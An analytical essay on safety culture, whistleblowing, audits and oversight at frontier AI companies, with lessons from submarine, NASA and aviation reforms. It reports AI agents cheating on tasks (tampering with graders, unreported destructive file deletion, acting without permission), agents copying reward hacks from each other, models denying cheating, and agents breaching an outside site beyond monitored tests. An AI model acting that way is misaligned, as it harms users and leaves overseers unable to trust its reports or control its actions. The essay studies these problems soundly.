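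xAI once had a legal commitment to the public as well. In April 2023 it became a benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. It gave up that status in May 2024, yet it still described itself as a benefit corporation in court a year later. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. A company that can drop a public commitment so quietly gives its staff little to appeal to when they object to a decision.

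Safe Superintelligence took the most direct approach to deadlines by planning to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In its founding statement, the company promised to avoid the distraction of management overhead and product cycles, and to shield its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. In September 2024, it had about ten employees, $1 billion, few layers of management and no customers.

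In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the plan might change because the work could take a long time and he saw value in letting the public experience powerful AI before it became extreme. A company without products also has no customers or outside testers to find its mistakes. The institute chooses which companies to grade largely by the models they have released, so it does not grade Safe Superintelligence. If employees there ignored a colleague's concern, outsiders would have almost no way to learn of it.

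### What the ratings reward

For the July 2026 edition of the index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents and news reports and sent each company 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

Only one of the 37 indicators directly addresses whether staff can raise concerns without fear. It is one of four indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would make up about 4% of the overall grade. The institute acknowledges that its method "may undervalue" safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

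Two other indicators cover whistleblowing policies. To judge the quality of these policies, the institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether the policy protects people who make an honest mistake. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. These differences are too small to mean much, especially since a company scores 0 on any item the institute has no information about. Google has no public policy and earned much of its score by answering the institute's questions. xAI did not reply in 2026, so its score of 1.0 is based on its 2025 answers.

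On individual items, Anthropic was the only large American company to score points for a system that lets investigators reply to anonymous reports. OpenAI was the only one to get full marks for telling people within three months what had happened to their report. No company scored any points for checking for retaliation a year after an investigation, or for measuring whether its reporting system works.

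A company can have a good policy and a bad record. Meta averaged 4.7 for its policy, but it obtained an emergency ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The index lists no recent retaliation case at Anthropic, and none from any period at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of cases at the last three.

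An anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence. The institute's standard of good practice includes a survey in which at least 70% of employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but the institute cites no such survey for any of the nine companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to report risks, helped the institute analyse the policies. The scores from that analysis were based on documents and company answers, not on a poll of insiders.

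A more detailed study from December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, relied entirely on documents, comparing 12 companies' published safety frameworks with 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so closing many of the gaps doesn't require new science. More than half of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk. The low marks for risk culture mainly reflect how little the companies had written about encouraging staff to speak up.

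An accurate answer to a questionnaire can still leave out an important problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it used software to check all its standard internal coding agents for misbehaviour. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during hacking tests that the software did not cover. The institute's index gave OpenAI its best grade for risk assessment that summer. Its reviewers had also criticized the company for finishing outside safety tests only after many employees were already using a model, so they had noticed that OpenAI was least careful before release.

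### What the models do

Testing the models avoids relying on what companies write. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faced 25 scenarios, with five attempts at every version (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the software that scores the task and doing something the agent had no permission to do. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

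| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) | Share of runs in which its models cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 5.7 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) to 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 5.6 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Unknown |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
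| Safe Superintelligence | Not graded | Not graded | Unknown |

If each company is represented by its best model, the grades and the cheating rates rank the four companies that have both in nearly the same order, with only OpenAI and Anthropic swapping places. But two unrelated rankings of four companies would agree at least this closely one time in six.

Cheating rates on the test varied widely between models from the same company. Google's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, although they all came from a company with one owner and one set of policies. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. A company's culture is unlikely to differ that much between two models, so much of the variation must come from how developers trained each one. Developers may also put less effort into a cheap, fast model than into their best one.

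Culture could still have some influence. If an engineer notices that a model cheats during training and managers let the team fix it, the finished model should cheat less. But a skilled training team could produce the same result at a company whose managers ignore every other warning. OpenAI's very low rate came a few months after a public disaster involving cheating agents, when it had strong reason to work on this problem. It also came the same autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, in circumstances that are still disputed.

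The result also depends on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had given five earlier models hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. On another of Gray Swan's tests, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Gray Swan keeps its test items secret so that developers can't train on them, and Faisal reports that the company funds its public tests itself. It also sells private testing to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

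### Fewer people for each result

AI agents make team size harder to define, because a company can grow quickly by running more agents without hiring anyone. Each employee then becomes responsible for much more work.

Suppose ten engineers can carefully read 1,000 test results a week. If their company runs 1,000 tests a week, they can read every result. If agents let them run 100,000, they can read 1%. They would then have about an 18% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 20 of that week's results.

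The volunteer's dilemma suggests that assigning one reader to a result instead of ten could make a report more likely, as long as that person reads it.

Companies can use other AI models to select which results people read. Suppose a monitoring model flags 90% of the faulty results and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would send the engineers 18 real faults and about 500 false alarms. About 97% of the alarms would be false, but the engineers would have time to check them all, and they would find far more faults than by reading 1% of the results at random. However, they would never see any kind of fault the monitor could not detect.

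AI agents also replace colleagues who might have objected. An agent has no visa or shares to lose, so some common reasons people stay silent don't apply to it. Whether it reports a problem depends on how its developers trained it, and the case of the agent that deleted another team's file is a reason for concern.

AI agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work that passed the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a different task, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared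 with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

This looks like a very fast version of Vaughan's normalization of deviance, except that the agents may have copied an example that worked without judging whether it was acceptable. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid's results suggest that limiting which agents can read each other's work would slow the spread of cheating. But it would also make it harder for agents to find each other's mistakes, so a company would face the same choice about compartmentalizing work that the Army faced at Oak Ridge.

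A company with 20 people and 10,000 AI agents would have hardly any managers, but it would still divide its work into thousands of pieces and depend on summaries of them, as a very large organization does. Structural secrecy could therefore be severe even if all 20 people talked to each other every day.

### Too many differences between six companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each have a different ownership arrangement, yet all four companies weakened their commitments to pause. None of these arrangements was enough to protect the commitments from competition. Some may still have delayed or softened the change, but that is impossible to tell without knowing what the same company would have done under another owner.

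It is hard to attribute a company's good or bad safety culture to any one feature. Even if size, funding horizon, publicity pressure and secrecy each had only two levels, there would be 16 combinations, and six companies could cover at most six. Anthropic and xAI differ in their owners, their leaders' views on AI risk and the kind of people who apply to work there. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, so its higher grades could reflect whom it attracts and have little to do with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

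A pattern in only six companies can also appear by chance. Suppose coin tosses decided whether each company's culture was labeled good or bad, and more tosses decided whether each company had some yes-or-no feature. The chance that the feature would perfectly separate the good cultures from the bad ones, in either direction, is about 3%. With 20 such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 47%. Anyone who looks at enough facts about these companies will probably find one that seems to explain the differences in their cultures.

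Following a single company over time removes some of these differences, but several things can change at once. SpaceX bought xAI between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh place. In the same period, xAI failed for the first time to answer the institute's questions, which would have lowered its grade even if nothing inside the company had changed. Reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children also counted against it. It is therefore impossible to tell from the grades how much the purchase contributed to the fall.

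## Reforms meant to get warnings heard

Studying a reform can reveal more about cause and effect than comparing six different companies, because much of the organization stays the same. But most reforms follow a disaster, which also brings new equipment, new managers and frightened staff. Even if no accidents follow a reform, the reform may be only part of the reason.

### Taking safety away from whoever owns the schedule

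On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. It had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that inspectors had tested 145 of them during the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, on condition that this did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all, but the Navy let the submarine sail. Investigators think that at least one joint burst and flooded the engine room, and that ice then blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks.

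The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, 54 days later. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes how the programme divides power among three authorities. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office audits the other two. Any of the three can stop a submarine's certification until someone resolves a problem, so a worried engineer does not have to persuade the person whose job is to deliver on time.

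Certification depends on records that others can check, such as a signed weld form or the result of a pressure test. If the record is missing, the Navy does not certify the work, however good it is. The builders therefore have to prove that a submarine is safe, whereas the engineers at Thiokol were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. Audit teams have 20 to 30 members, about 80% of them from other shipyards and offices in the programme, and they look for problems without assigning blame. The teams also audit headquarters every two years.

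Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 15 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea since, according to *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019). It did lose the Scorpion, with 99 men, in 1968, after postponing that submarine's SUBSAFE inspections to shorten an overhaul. The Scorpion probably isn't a clean comparison case, because Leveson thinks one of its own torpedoes most likely exploded, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

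Luck is unlikely to explain the record. Losses had already slowed to one every six years after 1945. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about nine more submarines by 2019, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 in 1,000. But the Navy also corrected the faults in Thresher's design, and its later submarines were better in other ways. Leveson offers her reasons for SUBSAFE's success as hypotheses.

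The three-way division of power cannot explain the whole safety record either, because the Navy made the safety office independent only in September 1985. By then the programme had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine. Reviews in the mid-1980s, however, found that staff had grown complacent and begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Independence may therefore have done more to keep a good programme from declining than to make it good.

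SUBSAFE covers only flooding and the ability to surface afterwards, not fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker set a blaze that led the Navy to scrap the submarine Miami. Records can also be false. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes a metallurgist who faked strength tests for 32 years, on about half the steel castings her foundry made for the Navy. The steel went into 30 submarines. The paperwork did not expose the fraud, which came to light in 2017 when an employee in the laboratory noticed that someone had altered the test cards.

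About 40,000 people work in the submarine safety programme, many of them for private contractors, so neither size nor commercial employment rules out this kind of reform. The reform changes the effect of deadlines because the person who owns the schedule no longer decides what is safe enough. Someone must still set the safety standard, which is harder for an AI model than for a pipe. An independent authority at an AI company could start with rules that are easy to check, such as requiring monitoring software for every hacking test. Compliance with that rule is as verifiable as a weld form, and the rule would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

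### NASA's version

NASA knew about SUBSAFE before it lost Columbia. The agency had been comparing its methods with the Navy's since August 2002, and its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) describes plans for NASA staff to watch a SUBSAFE audit. Forty Navy specialists spent 13 to 17 January 2003 at Kennedy Space Center learning how NASA prepared shuttles, and Columbia launched from there on the 16th.

NASA also believed it already had much of what SUBSAFE offered. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) heard in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board found otherwise and recommended an independent technical authority with control over safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA set one up in 2005 and soon rearranged it so that engineers and safety officers at each centre could take objections to headquarters without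 going through the programme they were checking.

Its first big test came in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station until another shuttle fetched them. The two officials put their objections on record but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery came home safely. Griffin still took the warning into account, since his reason for launching addressed it. In 2003, the equivalent objection never reached anyone with his authority.

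The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was already a 67% chance of 22 safe flights in a row. Seven members of the group that checked NASA's response to the Columbia report also warned that ticking off recommendations one at a time could make NASA's progress look better than it was (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*).

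Almost two decades later, in June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two NASA astronauts on its first crewed flight. Thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a short time it could not be fully controlled. NASA's investigators found that the wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. The agency's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that advocacy for the programme "exceeded reasonable bounds" and had created a culture of mistrust, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

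NASA still had its technical authorities in 2024, so they were evidently not enough. Money may be part of the reason, because Boeing's fixed-price contract made it absorb most of the overruns, which passed $2 billion. NASA's light supervision left the agency without the knowledge to judge the Starliner capsule for itself. An independent engineer cannot object to a fault that the contractor's data do not reveal. But the agency did bring Starliner back empty and fly the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule, a decision that embarrassed both NASA and Boeing.

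### Confessing to someone who cannot punish you

Technical authorities help warnings move up within an organization, and aviation has also found a way to pass them between organizations. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

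The FAA set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the scheme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports. Analysts remove names and other identifying details, issue alerts about urgent hazards and put a selection of the reports in a public database. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

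The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will describe their own mistakes if the recipient cannot punish them and the regulator gives them a reason to report. It is much harder to tell how many crashes the system has prevented, because after the TWA accident the FAA also made airliners carry alarms that warn of approaching ground, and flying has become safer since then for many other reasons. The number of reports is inconclusive for the same reason that it was in English hospitals.

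A report also doesn't oblige anyone to act. The system can circulate a warning, but it cannot ground an aircraft. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, a captain used the system to call the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", and the second crash came four months later.

For AI companies, a similar scheme would reduce the harm from secrecy between competitors. Staff could describe a test that went wrong without publishing how their model works. Keeping them anonymous would be difficult, though, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas US airlines make thousands of flights a day. If someone had reported in May 2026 that agents were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, OpenAI's managers would have recognized the case at once and probably identified the team.

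### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Staff can go to a regulator or a reporter when nobody inside will listen. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) examines what happened to 30 people who exposed wrongdoing in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% were insiders, most of them mid-level employees or executives.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
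|---|---|
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered career harm | 43–57% |
| Gained in their careers | 17–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

The ranges come from missing information. The lower figure excludes all the unclear cases from the row, and the upper figure includes them.

Beri and Baker drew the cases at random, but from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. Someone who quietly tipped off a regulator and went back to work would not be on either list. Beri and Baker accept that this probably explains much of the 13% figure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and the public knows almost none of the senders' names.

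Fame could bias the figures for career harm in either direction. A dramatic dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, which would make whistleblowing look more dangerous than it usually is. But fame can also help whistleblowers. Erin Brockovich, who is in the sample, received $2.5 million from the settlement she helped to win. The study is therefore good evidence that exposing wrongdoing can ruin a career, but not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

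Half of the 30 first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. These figures don't show that internal reporting seldom works, because the list contains only famous cases, and a problem that a manager fixed after the first conversation would not have become one.

The sample includes David Lochridge, a senior employee of the submersible company OceanGate. OceanGate fired him in 2018 after he criticized the safety of its vessel Titan, and he then complained to the federal workplace safety agency. The Titan imploded in 2023, killing five people. OceanGate had declined to have it independently certified and had partly avoided regulation by diving in international waters. A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct may do little for an employee like Lochridge if the company's most dangerous conduct is legal.

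### What the law protects

Much of what worries AI researchers is also legal. California's governor asked a group of academics how the state should oversee frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named whistleblower protection as a key way to make the industry less opaque. Three months later the state passed SB 53, which directly addresses warnings about legal conduct.

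| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Does it cover lawful but dangerous practices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
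| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extended to its own rules from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | The company or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public | Only if the practice defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

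SB 53 sets a high bar by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-run cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach might have struggled to show that they reasonably feared harm on that scale. After the breach, the same complaint would be much easier to defend. A programmer outside the safety teams who noticed the same gap would not count as a covered employee, though older California law protects anyone who reports illegal conduct.

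Protection also depends on who receives the warning. SB 53's list of recipients includes neither journalists nor outside evaluators, so a researcher who tells METR too much cannot rely on that part of the law. The EU directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It covers a narrower range of concerns than SB 53, but the AI Act reduces the difference by obliging developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless practice may break the law even if no rule mentions it.

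Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as American financial regulators do, at 10 to 30% or more. This works badly for dangers that break no law, since there is no penalty to share. Rewards would also be small under SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Thirty percent of the maximum fine is $300,000, less than a fifth of the value of the shares that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

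All three measures make speaking up less risky, and the volunteer's dilemma suggests that this risk matters more than the number of witnesses. The measures don't help someone who never learns the relevant fact, and they don't remove a manager's reasons to hurry.

### Hotlines, independent safety units and auditors

Most AI staff will raise a concern with their employer first. A typical company gives them a choice of a line manager, a safety or compliance team, a hotline, and sometimes a committee of the board. SB 53 requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses the channel, and report to officers and directors at least quarterly.

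Secrecy inside a company weakens the hotline that is supposed to compensate for it, because anonymity depends on how many people could have written the report. If 200 employees knew about a worrying test result, a manager who wanted to retaliate would have little idea whom to blame. If the company had compartmentalized the work so that only four knew, the manager would have a one-in-four chance of guessing right without any evidence.

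A hotline also delivers the concern to people who may want a launch to go ahead. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed giving safety teams some of the independence of the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and cannot be fired merely for displeasing the president. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the advisory group that reviewed dangerous capabilities, its members changed every year, and nothing protected them from removal. The board relied on the group to tell it when to overrule the chief executive. Caputo called for board confirmation of appointments, protection against dismissal, and separate funding that did not depend on the company's growth.

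This would give the safety team longer-term funding even if the rest of the company depended on each new investment round. One weakness, which Caputo partly concedes, is that a company's board can rewrite its own rules, whereas the Federal Reserve's independence comes from an act of Congress, which a president cannot repeal alone. The board can also be replaced. Within days of Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors had forced out most of the board that dismissed him. Independence also doesn't ensure that warnings reach the safety team. OpenAI's response leaders in July 2026 would not have known about the message board even if they had held lifetime appointments.

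Auditors can go looking for such facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders examine whole companies, including unreleased models, governance records and interviews with staff. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain business from such audits, but they are right to ask for broad access. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach, they had excellent access to transcripts but almost none to the decisions that came before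 it.

There is unusually strong evidence that it matters who pays an auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the trial changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. The result may also not carry over fully to AI companies, since pollution is easier to measure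 than a company's willingness to hear bad news.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. This makes it easier to pick an undemanding auditor.

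The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. A company that hires nobody by New Year's Day would embarrass itself and irritate the government, but no court could punish it for breaking the accord. The proposals by Caputo and by Brundage and colleagues are not binding either.

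SB 53 and the EU's rules bind companies. SB 53 also gives some legal force to promises that began as voluntary, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A developer can avoid a fine by weakening its framework first, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from softening its pledge to pause. But the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

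### One project, an international laboratory or several companies

Audits and hotlines leave companies competing with each other, and some people would prefer to end that competition by merging the work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would and should take charge of building superintelligence, because start-ups could not keep it secret from China and could not be trusted to command it.

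*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, argues tentatively against merging Western projects. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder. A single project could have better security, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies. The paper judges the overall effects on racing and security uncertain. It judges the effect on concentration of power clearly bad, because a few people would hold enormous power with no rival project to act as a check.

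Critics can reply that this undervalues the first effect. Now that the leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause, a convincing warning has to prevail at each of them, rather than only once as in a single project.

Secrecy can undo the safety advantage that a single project has over competing companies. Suppose each of four companies has a 30% chance of discovering a hazard and tells the others if it does. The chance that at least one discovers it is 76%. If each company then has a 60% chance of stopping, all four stop only 13% of the time, so the hazard is both found and avoided in about 10% of cases. A single project with a 50% chance of finding the hazard and the same 60% chance of stopping avoids it in 30% of cases. But if secrecy halves both chances, because fewer people see the evidence and nobody outside can ask questions, the project avoids the hazard in only 7.5% of cases.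 These figures are invented, and a real single project might do better or worse. Ending the race justifies a good deal of secrecy, but supporters of a single project need to show that the secrecy would not do more harm than ending the race does good.

The Manhattan Project's record at Oak Ridge and with Szilard's petition suggests the loss could be large. A researcher who resigned from a single national AI project would also have no American competitor to join.

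Others take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Its member states pay in proportion to their national income, which lets it fund projects over exceptionally long periods. It approved its largest particle collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, considered a similar joint project for AI safety research. They worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and that those companies might refuse to give it access to their models.

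| Form | Racing | Secrecy | Where a rejected warning can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | Strong | Moderate, since companies guard their methods but staff move between them | A rival, a regulator, a reporter |
| One national project | None at home, possibly more abroad | Severe, if the government classifies the work | Official inspectors or Congress |
| International laboratory | Low among members, unchanged with outsiders | Depends on whether members let it publish | Any member government |

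An international laboratory looks best in the table, but it is the hardest to create, and it might not be as open as CERN. CERN's founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to make its results public. Before its Large Hadron Collider started, some people feared that it might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. Five physicists, four of them from CERN, published a review in 2008 explaining that cosmic rays had caused more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. A committee of outside scientists examined the argument, and any physicist could look for a mistake in it. When Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether a bomb would ignite the air, nobody outside the project could check their work. Governments that paid for a laboratory to build the most powerful AI in the world would be much less willing than CERN's members to let it publish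 everything a critic needed to check its safety.
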